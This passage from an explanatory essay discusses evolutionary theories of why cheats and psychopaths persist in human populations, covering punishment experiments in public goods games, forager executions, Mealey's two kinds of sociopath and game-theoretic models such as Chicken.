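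When the rule is about letters and numbers, usually fewer than a quarter of participants get it right. Most succeed with a rule such as "anyone who takes food from the store must have worked that day", checking the person who took food and the person who did not work. Cosmides found that people did similarly well with unfamiliar rules set in invented cultures. When she reversed the order of the rule, people still tended to pick the cards that would reveal a cheat, even though those were no longer the logically correct ones.

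Critics accept that people do well on these versions but dispute the explanation. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak argued that people have general ways of reasoning about permission and obligation, which apply whether or not anyone is cheating. Dan Sperber and his colleagues attributed success to wording that draws attention to the relevant cases, and found that people also did well with rules that involved no exchange. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that checking whether people obey a rule is a different logical task from checking whether a statement is true, so the two versions can't be fairly compared.

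Cosmides and Tooby responded with evidence that reasoning about exchange can be impaired separately from other reasoning. They and their colleagues described a brain-damaged man who did much worse on rules about exchange than on rules about safety precautions, though a single patient is not conclusive evidence. The task gives participants the facts they need or lets them look those facts up. It shows that people know what to check, which helps with a cheat who leaves traces, but it does not test whether they can recognise a cheat by his manner.

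### When signals stay honest

A sign of honesty stays reliable only while dishonest people cannot profit by copying it. In Frank's example, a defector who passes as a cooperator can earn 6 instead of 2, so imitation is worthwhile unless it costs him more than 4. The sign can cost an honest person nothing. In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) constructed examples in which cost-free signals stay honest even though the two sides have conflicting interests, whereas many biologists had held that signals need a cost to stay honest.

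According to Collins, Frank argued that people would ignore an emotional sign that anyone could copy, so the signs they still rely on must be hard to copy. Manson and colleagues object that this may not last, because a mutation that let defectors produce the sign as easily as cooperators do would spread. They consider a continuing arms race more plausible, in which deceivers and their sceptical partners both improve, resulting in frequent cooperation and rare exploitation.

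A sign of cooperation becomes less informative as more defectors copy it. Suppose 25 per cent of people are defectors, and every cooperator shows the sign. If half the defectors copy it, 86 per cent of the people who show it are cooperators. If all of them copy it, the figure falls to 75 per cent, the same as in the whole population, so looking for the sign is no longer useful. Cooperators can then choose partners better only by finding another sign.

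When cheats are rare, a cheat gains more from better deception than a cooperator gains from better detection. Myagkov and Orbell cite Frank's argument that natural selection favours more scrutiny when cheats do more damage, and add that it should also favour better deception when cheating brings larger gains. With Frank's payoffs and 2 per cent defectors, perfect detection is worth only 0.08 per meeting to a cooperator, who seldom meets a cheat, while a perfect disguise is worth about 3.9 per meeting to a defector, who needs it almost every time. But with so few defectors, mutations that improve the disguise also arise less often.

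### How well psychopathic people fake sincerity

If Frank's theory is right, people who feel no guilt will show no signs of it, and others will avoid them. Collins doubts this because many psychopaths can appear trustworthy. He suggests that cheats may stay rare because people find them out afterwards, which damages the cheats' reputations. If so, reputation does more than emotional signs to keep cheats rare.

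Ene and colleagues cite three papers to support the claim that people with psychopathic traits appear genuine when they deceive. Clinical descriptions agree, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The PCL-R includes superficial charm and pathological lying among its items, so the scoring itself creates some link between high scores and skilful deceit.

The students in the small-talk experiment also completed a questionnaire on psychopathy. Their partners expected more cooperation from those who scored higher on callousness and manipulation, as one would expect if such people come across as charming. But the scores had no clear relation to the partners' expectations until the researchers adjusted for each partner's own choice and several other factors.

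Charm may not fully hide psychopathy. Manson and colleagues cite research in which observers judged psychopathy accurately from brief samples of behaviour, and they suspect that their own participants had the necessary cues but misinterpreted them. Video viewers who knew about the game correctly expected people who scored high on psychopathy to defect more against those who had interrupted them, but the viewers' guesses overall were no better than chance.

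The students in that experiment had no reason to fake sincerity during the conversation, because they did not yet know a game was coming. A better test would have people with known PCL-R scores talk to strangers before an announced game, when anyone who planned to defect would benefit from seeming honest.

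## Punishment by individuals and by groups

Identifying a cheat helps only if people then do something about him. If one villager never helps clear a shared irrigation channel, the others can stop clearing it too, but then everybody's fields dry out. They can instead fine him, beat him, shut him out or, in extreme cases, kill him.

### Why groups need a targeted response

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, start from the problem that withdrawing cooperation penalises the other contributors along with the cheat. A reciprocator in a group has to decide how many cheats to tolerate. If she keeps contributing regardless, the cheats benefit from her work without contributing. If she stops as soon as anyone else does, a few cheats are enough to end cooperation almost everywhere. When 5 per cent of people are cheats,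 a single partner is honest 95 per cent of the time, but the other 19 members of a group of 20 are all honest only 38 per cent of the time, and in a group of 100 the figure is below 1 per cent.

Economists study the alternative with the public goods game. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used a version in which four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so it produces 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.4 to the contributor. The players then see what the others gave and can assign each of them up to 10 deduction points. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

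| What happens | The cheat earns | Each of the others earns |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute everything | no cheat | 32 |
| One keeps everything and nobody responds | 44 | 24 |
| The others stop contributing too | 20 | 20 |
| The others contribute and spend 5 points on him between them | 29 | 22.3 |

The cheat gains 12 by keeping his tokens. Five deduction points remove 15, leaving him 3 worse off than if he had contributed. If he contributes in the next round, each of the others earns 32 instead of 24, and their combined gain is several times what they spent on punishing him.

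### Contributors who leave punishment to others

Each of the three would still prefer someone else to do the punishing. Suppose two of them spend 2.5 points each and the third spends nothing. The punishers earn 21.5 that round and the third player earns 24, and if the cheat reforms, all three benefit equally. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishers provide a public good of their own, which contributors who do not punish can exploit. Theorists call this second-order free-riding. If it goes unchecked, punishers become rare and cheats again earn more than contributors.

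Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) argue in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that the second-order problem is milder than the original one. In the game above, a contributor earns 20 less than a cheat in the same group, however many cheats there are. But the gap between a punisher and a contributor who doesn't punish shrinks as cheating becomes rarer. If punishing each act of cheating takes 5 points from the punisher, and one punisher does all the punishing, he falls behind by 5 points per round when someone cheats every round, but by only 0.1 on average when someone cheats once in 50 rounds. A modest advantage for groups that contain punishers can make up for a gap that small.

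Another solution is to punish people who fail to punish. Boyd and Richerson call a strategy moralistic if the people using it follow a rule, punish those who break it and also punish those who let rule-breakers off. Suppose a person loses 1 point by following the rule, 0.5 by punishing someone and 3 by being punished. In a population of moralists, a person who breaks the rule saves 1 point but loses 3, and a person who neglects to punish saves 0.5 but loses 3. Both end up worse off than if they had complied, so the rule is stable.

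This calculation does not include the benefit of the rule. Boyd and Richerson showed that moralistic punishment can stabilise any behaviour that puts the individual at a disadvantage, whether or not it helps the group. The rule could require people to clear the channel, or to hand a tenth of the harvest to a bully and punish anyone who refuses.

*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) describes a mild case of punishment encouraging harmful behaviour. Players in an experiment could contribute to a project that made both them and their group poorer. In one version, they contributed an average of 5.6 units per round when they could punish each other and 1.6 when they could not. In the other version, the averages were 3.4 and 0.7. People who contributed less than their co-players received more than three times as much punishment as people who contributed more, even though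 contributing less was better for everyone.

### Punishing only when enough others will join in

Even if punishment is stable once it is common, the first punishers in a population of cheats lose more than they gain, because each must take on a whole group alone. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, argue that this problem arises because earlier models unrealistically assumed that punishers attack every defector automatically. According to the ethnography they cite, people first discuss the offender, then act together, and hold back if they doubt that punishment will work or that most of the group considers it legitimate.

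The paper's main example has groups of 18 that last 25 rounds on average. Each contribution takes 1 unit from the contributor and produces either 2 or 4 units, which the whole group shares. Punishment takes 1.5 units from the target. A lone punisher also loses 1.5, but several punishers together lose less in total, because an outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt anyone. When four members punish together, each loses about 0.09 units per offender.

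When a group forms, punishers give up 1.5 units of payoff to signal that they are willing to punish. If enough others also signal, they contribute and punish anyone who doesn't contribute. Otherwise they do neither, so a lone punisher loses only the 1.5 units. Non-punishers start contributing only after the group has punished them, and they continue for as long as they expect to be punished for stopping.

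A punisher does better than a non-punisher only when his group has exactly as many punishers as it needs. If it has too few, his signal has no effect, and if it has more than enough, the others could have punished without him. As punishers spread, fewer groups are one punisher short, and the population settles at a mix of punishers and non-punishers. If four punishers are enough, groups achieve about two thirds of the gains from cooperation that they would achieve under stricter thresholds.

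Rare punishers can't spread if groups form at random. When punishers make up 1 per cent of the population, the chance that a punisher has at least three others among his 17 companions is about 0.06 per cent. Boyd and colleagues therefore assume a little kinship within groups, with a relatedness of 0.07, roughly the average among foragers. Each of a punisher's companions then has about an 8 per cent chance of being a punisher too, and by a rough calculation the chance of having at least three rises to 15 per cent. That is enough for rare punishers to spread if a contribution produces 4 and the group needs no more than four punishers. If a contribution produces only 2, punishers must start out more common to spread.

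The result still holds with second-order free-riders, who contribute whenever they see enough signals but never punish. They do better than the original non-punishers and replace them. The share of punishers stays about the same, because a group that is one punisher short still gets no cooperation, and the person who becomes the missing punisher gains from doing so. Liars who signal and then don't punish can't gain either, because they lose more by signaling than they save by not punishing.

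In the model, defectors contribute as reliably as anyone else once they have been punished. That may be true of an ordinary shirker, but if someone kept offending despite repeated punishment, the group would have to either keep bearing the burden of punishing him or find a way to get rid of him.

### Experiments with fines

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the best-known experiment on costly punishment in 2002. They had 240 students play a public goods game in groups of four, for six rounds with punishment and six without. To punish, a player gave up 1 unit to take 3 from another player, as in the later study by Herrmann and colleagues. A Macmillan textbook figure based on their data, *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, shows contributions rising from round to round when players could punish and falling when they could not.

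The groups changed after every round, so if a cheat reformed after being punished, other people benefited. A purely selfish player would never have punished anyone, yet 84 per cent of the students did at least once. Fehr and Gächter attributed this to anger at free riders. According to *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, people in later experiments punished defectors even when others could not immediately see it, which makes it less likely that they were trying to impress anyone.

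Punishment can raise contributions and still leave a group poorer. In the game described above, each deduction point destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, while each extra token contributed creates a net gain of 0.6. A point therefore raises the group's total earnings only if it leads players to contribute nearly seven more tokens. Boyd and colleagues note that in experiments without coordination, the total cost of punishment often exceeds the gains from cooperation, but that punishment often raises average earnings when players can communicate or coordinate.

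Uncertainty can also weaken punishment. *The cost of noise* (2022) describes an online game with 320 people from 41 countries, in which each unit spent on punishment removed exactly 3 from the target in the control group and a random amount averaging 3 in the other groups. Punishment of uncertain strength did not sustain cooperation. Agreement among the punishers may not help if they are unsure who cheated, and a careful cheat can create that doubt. In *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* (2017), an experiment with 252 people, consensual punishment failed to promote cooperation when players received unreliable information about each other's contributions.

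### When cheats punish cooperators

Free riders in these games can also punish the people who contribute. Herrmann and colleagues studied 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and nobody learned who had punished them. The researchers called punishment antisocial when the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

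Students punished free riders about equally hard in most places, but antisocial punishment, which means punishing people who gave as much as the punisher or more, varied widely. It was rarest in Boston. In some cities, it was as harsh as the punishment of people who gave less than the punisher. The table shows average contributions out of 20 in eight of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
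|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its students contributed when punishment was possible (a rank correlation of −0.90). Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. Players punished in one round were more likely to punish cooperators in the next. They couldn't know who had fined them, and high contributors were the most obvious people to suspect.

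In the cities where antisocial punishment later proved common, contributions were already lower in the first round, before anyone had been punished, so distrust may have caused part of both the low contributions and the antisocial punishment. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weak rule of law, and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Correlations across 16 groups of students can't show which came first, but they do count against the idea that private revenge makes up for bad courts, because fines worked worst where the courts were weakest.

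Players can also time their revenge. In *I Dare You to Punish Me* (2012), 96 people played three series of five rounds. Once they could guess how long a series would last, spending on punishment jumped in its final round. About ten people in each of those series were responsible for the jump. They were often retaliating for something that had happened several rounds earlier, and nobody could punish them in return during the same series.

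The coordinated punishment model assumes that defectors accept their fines and never retaliate. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) reports in its title that the result fails without this assumption. A rival explanation of how punishment gets started has the same problem. Boyd and Mathew (2007), in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*, describe a model by Christoph Hauert and others in which people can stay out of the common project and live on a small income. These loners displace defectors, who have nobody left to exploit, and their presence lets punishers spread even when they start out rare. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods game*, allowed every type of player to punish every other type in such a game. Punishment then no longer increased cooperation, and selection often favoured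 antisocial punishment.

Fining a cheat at one's own expense is therefore an unreliable defence among equals if the cheat is ready to fight back, because he only has to make punishing him worse for the punisher than putting up with him.

### Shutting the cheat out

Exclusion can avoid the second-order problem. Suppose the 20 tokens in the public goods game stand for a day's hunting and the players divide the catch. If three hunt and one stays at home, the catch is worth 96. Divided four ways, that gives each player 24, and the one who stayed at home has 44, including the 20 he kept. If the hunters refuse him a share, they get 32 each and he has only his 20. Each hunter gains 8 by excluding him, so they don't need to be public-spirited to do it. Hunters can withhold meat, but the villagers in the opening example may be unable to cut off one field from the channel, and no one can exclude a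 neighbour from the benefits of a safer valley.

Exclusion does more harm when a person has fewer other ways to get by. Ostracism was probably close to a death sentence for mobile foragers. Ene and colleagues mention a study of the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in Congo, in which people with larger social networks had a higher body mass index and more children, although good health and having children may also help people build networks. An outcast in a city can buy food from strangers, and one who joins another group becomes the roving cheat described earlier.

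A violent man may refuse to leave a group. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued from the 1990s that foragers respond to such men in escalating steps. They criticise a would-be boss, laugh at him, ignore his orders and move camp without him, and if he still threatens people, they kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the ordinary members together dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. In a later survey of 50 foraging societies, chosen as the best available guide to how people lived before farming, he found reports of capital punishment in about half. He thought the true share was higher, because people under colonial rule had good reason to hide executions from officials and missionaries.

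Franz Boas reported in 1888 that a man on Baffin Island had killed three others, and that his neighbours wanted to be rid of him but did not dare attack. A headman from another settlement asked every man in the place whether the killer should die. When all had agreed, the headman took the killer hunting and shot him in the back. Richard Lee recorded the death of a !Kung man in the Kalahari who had also killed repeatedly. The community ambushed him in daylight, and the men shot him with poisoned arrows. After he died, men and women stabbed the body with spears, so that everyone shared the responsibility.

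These killings look much like coordinated punishment. On Baffin Island, nobody acted until everyone had consented, and among the !Kung, the dead man's relatives had no single killer to take revenge on. Bowles and Gintis, in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, cite Boehm's work as evidence that people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves the punishers worse off.

In 1976, the anthropologist Jane Murphy reported a concept close to sociopathy among Yupik speakers on an island in the Bering Sea. Their word *kunlangeta* refers to a man who repeatedly lies, steals and cheats, takes advantage of women while the other men are away, and ignores every reprimand. When she asked what people would once have done with a *kunlangeta*, one man guessed that somebody would have pushed him off the ice when nobody was looking. Murphy did not record an actual killing, though.

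### Whether executions tamed the species

The primatologist Richard Wrangham built a larger claim on this evidence in his 2019 book *The Goodness Paradox*. He distinguishes reactive aggression, the hot-tempered response to a threat or an insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned. Chimpanzees attack members of their own group more than a hundred times as often as human foragers do, yet humans are at least as capable of planned killing. To explain this, Wrangham proposes the execution hypothesis, that language allowed weaker men to plot against a violent one and kill him at little risk to themselves. He argues that over some 300,000 years, these killings removed enough hot-tempered men to make the species calmer.

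He calls the outcome self-domestication, because domestic animals also react less aggressively than their wild relatives. Many also have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller differences between the sexes, and human fossils show some of the same changes. In a Soviet experiment that began in 1959, Dmitri Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few dozen generations some had floppy ears and white patches. The foxes are weaker evidence than they once seemed, because in 2019 Kathryn Lord and others traced the stock to Canadian fur farms, where breeders had already selected for unusual looks. Softer, cooked food could also explain smaller human teeth and faces without any change in temper.

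Nobody knows the numbers that determine how strong this selection is. Suppose every generation killed the most aggressive 1 per cent of its men before they had children. Those men would be about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, so removing them would lower the average among fathers by 0.027 standard deviations. Mothers would be unaffected, so the average across both parents would fall by half as much. If genes account for 40 per cent of the variation, the low end of the range that Ene and colleagues give for psychopathy, the next generation would be less aggressive by about 0.005 standard deviations. At 25 years per generation, a change of one standard deviation would take less than 5,000 years.

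But if groups killed only one in ten of these men, and only after they had fathered half their children, selection would be 20 times weaker and the same change would take more than 90,000 years. That still fits Wrangham's timescale, unless aggressive men would otherwise have had more children than other men. An advantage of just over 5 per cent would cancel the effect. Boehm's survey doesn't show how often executions happened, because it counts a society with one remembered execution in a century the same as one with an execution every few years. Partner choice could also have favoured calmer people without any killing.

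Even if Wrangham's execution hypothesis is right, it explains the rarity of only some kinds of sociopath. Executions would have selected against men who lost their tempers in front of witnesses, and poor control of behaviour is one item on the PCL-R. They would have selected less strongly against patient, charming liars. Wrangham holds that planned aggression survived, and the executioners needed it, since ambushing a neighbour takes self-control and some deceit. Killing one offender may also give another the chance to exploit the group.

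The coalitions also made terrible mistakes. Boehm's foragers executed people for malicious sorcery, among other offences, though nobody can kill by magic. Bruce Knauft found that among the Gebusi of New Guinea, who garden as well as hunt, homicide accounted for nearly a third of adult deaths in the decades he studied, and most of the victims were suspected sorcerers. Killing on that scale is strong selection, but it acts against people who are unpopular or have few relatives to defend them, whether or not they are violent or dishonest. It could even favour skilled manipulators, who can get a group to kill a rival by starting a rumour about him.

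## Why harmful strategies persist at a low level

Most of the defences described so far would eliminate sociopaths entirely, so they can't explain why some remain. Tit-for-tat, for example, drives out every defector once reciprocators are common enough. But defectors persisted in two of the models, settling at about 9 per cent when victims could leave them and at 25 per cent when inspecting a partner took effort. In both models, defectors do well only when they are rare, which biologists call negative frequency-dependent selection. The best-known evolutionary theory of sociopathy rests on the same principle.

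### Mealey's two kinds of sociopath

In *The sociobiology of sociopathy*, Linda Mealey starts from Frank's argument that guilt, shame and love make people trustworthy and that others can see this. She adds that once people trust signs of these emotions, cheats gain by faking them. She expects the resulting arms race between cheats and their victims to leave a small number of cheats in the population.

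A population can keep a mixture of strategies in several ways, and Mealey lists five:

1. People inherit different strategies, and each person always uses the same one.
2. Everyone mixes the strategies at random in the same proportions.
3. Everyone picks a strategy to suit the situation.
4. Everyone is born with the same potential, and childhood experience fixes which strategy a person uses.
5. People inherit different reactions to childhood experience, so the same upbringing makes a cheat of one child and not of another.

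She argues that inherited strategies produce "primary" sociopaths and that inherited reactions to childhood produce "secondary" ones.

In Mealey's theory, primary sociopaths are people at the far end of an inherited predisposition to which many genes contribute. Their nervous systems respond weakly to threats of pain or punishment, so they don't learn to feel anxious about doing wrong, and the usual ways of raising children have little effect on them. They can still work out what other people think and want, but they reason about people much as a professional gambler reasons about odds. Mealey expects every society to have a small, constant share of primary sociopaths.

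Secondary sociopaths have normal emotions and a milder predisposition than primary sociopaths, and they cheat because they compete badly by honest means. Typically, neglectful or erratic parents leave the child with poor social skills. Other children reject him, he joins a group of fellow outcasts, and the group rewards him for delinquency. The number of secondary sociopaths should therefore rise and fall with poverty, competition and anonymity. Mealey later renamed primary sociopaths "psychopaths" and secondary sociopaths simply "sociopaths", as she explains in her reply to critics in *Commentary on Linda Mealey (1995), The sociobiology of sociopathy* (Stoltenberg, Hernandez Cruz and colleagues, 1997).

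Mealey predicts that sociopaths from prosperous families will nearly all be primary, because they have met few of the hardships that produce the secondary kind. She also predicts that when sociopathy becomes more common, the extra cases will be secondary. She thinks many of the genes behind primary sociopathy act mainly in the presence of male hormones, so a rise in secondary cases should narrow the gap in rates between men and women. She cites survey evidence that it does.

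### From the prisoner's dilemma to Chicken

Mealey describes cheating as a move in a prisoner's dilemma. The psychologist Andrew Colman objected in *Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, and mixed-strategy evolutionary equilibria* (1995) that this is the wrong game for her theory. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defectors do better than cooperators no matter how many defectors there are, so no stable mixture can form. Leaving and inspection produce a stable minority only because they change whom each type deals with.

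Colman proposed using Chicken, also known as Hawk-Dove, in which T > R > S > P. Two drivers race towards each other, and whoever swerves loses face. A driver who keeps going does best if the other swerves, but if neither swerves they crash, which is worse for each than swerving alone. The only difference from the prisoner's dilemma is that S exceeds P, so giving way to an exploiter is better than fighting him. *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory*, a teaching page from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, points out that a single swerver among drivers who never swerve does better than any of them, so swervers spread until there are enough of them for the other drivers to do well again.

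Colman and Wilson (1997), in *Antisocial personality disorder*, used replicator dynamics to model a whole population with these payoffs. The balance point is easy to derive when people meet at random in pairs. Let d be the share of people who exploit others.

- Exploiters earn T(1 − d) + Pd.
- Cooperators earn R(1 − d) + Sd.

Exploiters are ahead by (T − R)(1 − d) − (S − P)d. This is positive when d is close to 0, negative when d is close to 1, and zero when

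d = (T − R)/((T − R) + (S − P)).

Exploitation spreads when exploiters are below their equilibrium share of the population and declines when they are above it. For that share to be 2 per cent, the gain from cooperating instead of exploiting when facing an exploiter (S − P) must be 49 times the gain from exploiting instead of cooperating when facing a cooperator (T − R). This is true, for example, when T = 61, R = 60, S = 50 and P = 1.

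| Share of exploiters | Exploiters earn | Cooperators earn |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.4 | 59.9 |
| 2% | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| 10% | 55.0 | 59.0 |
| 50% | 31.0 | 55.0 |

In this example, an exploiter gains only 1 by taking advantage of a cooperator, but loses 49 by clashing with another exploiter instead of giving way.

Colman and Wilson did not expect to find that exploiters must be rare when their gain from a cooperator is far smaller than "the relative loss to the cooperator". This agrees with the formula only if that loss is S − P, the amount a cooperator would lose by fighting back. The formula does not include R − S, the harm to a victim who gives way, and increasing that harm can even make exploiters more common. If S falls from 50 to 25, a victim loses 35 instead of 10, giving way protects him less, and the equilibrium share of exploiters rises from 2 to 4 per cent.

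Colman and Wilson report that the model reproduces the known prevalence of antisocial personality disorder with suitable payoffs, but other payoffs would produce any other prevalence. A prevalence of 1 per cent needs a payoff ratio of 1 to 99, and the 4.5 per cent from the meta-analysis of psychopathy needs about 1 to 21. Without an independent measurement of the payoffs, the match shows only that frequency dependence could hold the disorder at that level.

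Defectors also stay rare in Chicken only if a fight takes far more from each of them than helping takes from a cooperator. Take the donation game, where a helper gives up c, and suppose that two defectors who meet also fight, each losing f. The game becomes Chicken once f exceeds c, and the formula reduces to d = c/f. If c is 1, defectors settle at 2 per cent only if each loses 50 in a fight, about 17 times the benefit of 3 that a cooperator's help provides. Feuding gangsters may do each other that much damage, but two swindlers who meet would probably see through each other and walk away. Chicken therefore fits violent exploiters better than charming ones, whose numbers seem more likely to depend on how carefully their victims check them.

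### Whether others replace imprisoned offenders

Colman and Wilson concluded that if people take up antisocial behaviour by learning or imitation, removing offenders makes exploitation more profitable for everyone else, and newcomers take their places. Suppose a town of 100,000 has 2,000 exploiters and the payoffs in the table above. The police lock up half the exploiters, which leaves 1,000 among 99,000 people. Exploiters now earn about 0.5 more than cooperators, so another 980 people become exploiters, which brings the total to 1,980 and the share back to 2 per cent.

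If exploiters only inherited their behaviour, and payoffs translated directly into numbers of children, an advantage of 0.5 on a base of 60 would give them less than 1 per cent more children per generation. Their share would instead need about 175 generations, or more than 4,000 years, to return to 1.9 per cent.

Times Higher Education reported that the research showed the "prison works" policy to be futile, and stated as fact that antisocial people acquire their behaviour through learning and imitation. Colman and Wilson said only that if this is so, other people will replace the offenders who are locked up. Prison can also deter people, which changes the payoffs. If the risk of punishment lowers an exploiter's expected payoff by 0.5 per dealing, the stable share of exploiters in the example drops from 2 to 1 per cent, and if it lowers the payoff by 1 or more, exploiters disappear. So the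 model casts doubt on locking people up merely to keep them off the streets, but gives no reason to doubt that penalties deter.

Mealey also recommends swift, reliable punishment as a deterrent, because primary sociopaths give little weight to distant consequences. She cites an estimate by the American National Research Council that making imprisonment 50 per cent more likely reduces crime twice as much as doubling the length of sentences. For those she believes cannot be socialised, she suggests exciting but lawful careers, such as stunt man, racing driver or talk show host.

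### Full-time and part-time exploiters

The formula gives the share of encounters in which someone exploits, which need not equal the share of people who are exploiters. If that share is 2 per cent, one person in 50 might exploit everyone they meet while the rest never do. Everyone might exploit in one dealing out of 50, or a tenth of the population might do so in one dealing out of five. Among strangers who meet at random, a cooperator earns the same in all three populations, so the formula is equally consistent with each of them.

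*Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* argues that the mix of harmful and cooperative behavior consists of a small number of psychopathic acts in a generally cooperative population. Most writers on psychopathy assume instead that it consists of a few psychopaths among many cooperators. If the paper is right, even an accurate estimate of the payoffs would not predict how many people qualify for a diagnosis.

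The extreme version, in which everyone exploits at the same low rate, conflicts with evidence that people differ. Mealey cites estimates that a typical American burglar commits about five crimes a year before being caught, while chronic offenders report 50 or more. In twin studies she reviews, genetic differences account for about 60 per cent of the variation in repeated property crime. If everyone followed the same random rule, there would be no lasting differences to inherit. But most exploitative acts may come from people who behave decently most of the time. Criminal records can't show whether this is true, because they leave out most lies, broken promises and petty frauds.

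### A model in which recklessness pays

Exploiters in the Chicken model survive because they become rare enough that they seldom meet each other. Testori, Eisenbarth and Hoyle (2022), in *Selfish risk-seeking can provide an evolutionary advantage*, tested another possibility, that selfish people do well because they take risks others avoid. They simulated a population that began with 250 agents, a tenth of them selfish risk-seekers and the rest generous and cautious.

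In each generation, the agents first gather food. Risk-seekers take 80 per cent of what is available to them and cautious agents take 50 per cent, but in some versions a quarter or half of the risk-seekers die in the attempt. Generous agents then put all their food into a common pot, and selfish agents put in a fifth of theirs. The pot grows by half, and everyone gets an equal share. Agents with more food have more offspring.

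Under these rules, when food is plentiful, a generous agent in the first generation has three offspring and a surviving selfish agent has six. Even if a quarter of the selfish agents die, the group still averages 4.5 offspring per agent. After 10,000 generations at that death rate, about 85 per cent of the population was selfish. When no risk-seekers died, the population outgrew its food supply and went extinct after about 70 generations.

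Testori and colleagues then made the generous agents match the previous generation's average contribution, much as many people do in experiments. Selfish agents still formed the majority when a quarter of them died, but generous agents formed the majority when none or half died. A third version added a small individual penalty for selfish agents. When half of the risk-seekers died and the community suffered no further damage, generous agents reached 70 per cent of the population.

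That still leaves 30 per cent of agents selfish, many times the prevalence of psychopathy. The model therefore gives a reason why selfish risk-seeking might persist, but not why it would be rare. The result also depends heavily on how the model handles inheritance. An agent's type depends partly on a background probability that can evolve. In the basic version it rose to about 90 per cent, so even generous parents often had selfish offspring. The researchers also treat selfishness and risk-seeking as a single trait, so the model can't show whether generous risk-seekers would do better than either type.

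### Defectors who return in waves

Defectors can also persist without a stable balance between strategies. Unconditional cooperators can spread by chance among tit-for-tat players, which allows defectors to return. With a benefit b = 3, a cost c = 1 and a 90 per cent chance of another round, a defector earns an average of 30 from each unconditional cooperator and 3 from each tit-for-tat player, while the cooperators and tit-for-tat players earn 20 from each other. Defectors therefore do better once unconditional cooperators exceed 63 per cent of the population, and they multiply until the unconditional cooperators are gone. If enough tit-for-tat players are left, they drive the defectors out, and the cycle can begin again.

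Nowak and Sigmund's simulations of reputation produced cycles of this kind. If a population consisted entirely of defectors for one year in 50 and had none in the other 49, the long-run average would be 2 per cent, but a survey in any one year would find either 0 or 100 per cent. A nationwide survey could find 2 per cent if many separate communities went through their cycles at different times. The defectors would then be concentrated in a few communities that had recently been unusually trusting.

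The evidence on psychopathy fits a roughly steady minority better than occasional waves. Clinicians have found low rates in several countries over a few decades, and Murphy's Yupik informants recognised the type in a very different society. However, no survey covers more than a small part of human history. Cycles seem more likely in behaviour that people copy quickly, such as a new kind of fraud that flourishes while its victims are careless.

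### Harmful mutations

Psychopathy could also be of no benefit to anyone and still persist, because new cases keep arising. Suppose that a fraction μ of cooperators' children turn into defectors by mutation, and that defectors have a proportion s fewer children than other people. In each generation, mutation adds about μ to the share of defectors, d, and selection removes about sd. The share settles at

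d = μ/s.

If psychopathic people had 5 per cent fewer children than others, mutation would have to produce one new case in every 2,000 births to keep prevalence at 1 per cent. A lone defector among tit-for-tat players earns 3 while everyone else earns 20. If psychopathic people were at the same disadvantage, they would have 85 per cent fewer children, and mutation would have to produce a new case in about every 120 births. Harmful mutations in any one gene are much rarer than either rate, so mutations in many different genes would have to be capable of causing psychopathy.

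A single mutation can affect aggression. Mealey describes an extended family whose affected men have a defective version of the gene for an enzyme that breaks down serotonin, and a history of unexplained aggressive outbursts. But outbursts are only one part of psychopathy, and this mutation doesn't explain charm or skilful lying. Brain injury can also produce something like psychopathy, as Don Stein mentions in the commentary by Stoltenberg and colleagues. According to *Specialised minds*, a review of evolutionary explanations of mental disorders, some cases of autism result from specific disruptions of development and need no explanation in terms of benefits. Psychopathy may likewise have several causes, so an advantage for some psychopathic people would not show that the others benefit.

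### Growing up where the future is uncertain

Ene and colleagues doubt that psychopaths follow a special strategy, because psychopathic traits vary continuously and natural selection seems to have shaped people to respond flexibly to their surroundings. They instead use life history theory, which studies how organisms divide time and energy among growth, survival and reproduction. A "fast" life history means having children early, taking risks and preferring immediate gains. It can be advantageous where people often die young or can't rely on anyone.

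When b = 3 and c = 1, cheating a tit-for-tat player does better than cooperating if the chance of meeting him again is below one third. Someone who grows up among people who keep moving away or dying may therefore do better by exploiting them, whether or not many others do the same. If everybody lived in such conditions, nearly everybody would exploit others. On this account, psychopathic behaviour would be rare because such conditions are rare, not because it fails when it becomes common.

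Mealey's theory of secondary sociopathy is similar, but she also expects the rewards of cheating to fall as more people cheat. Both explanations are complicated by the fact that parents supply genes as well as a home, and Mealey acknowledges that harsh and disrupted homes are more common when a parent is sociopathic. Adoption studies help to separate the two influences. She cites several in which children with both a criminal biological parent and a troubled adoptive home had a far higher risk than the sum of the two factors' separate effects. This suggests that neither genes nor childhood alone can explain sociopathy, but it doesn't show that the response was ever advantageous.

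### Any cut-off makes the extreme rare

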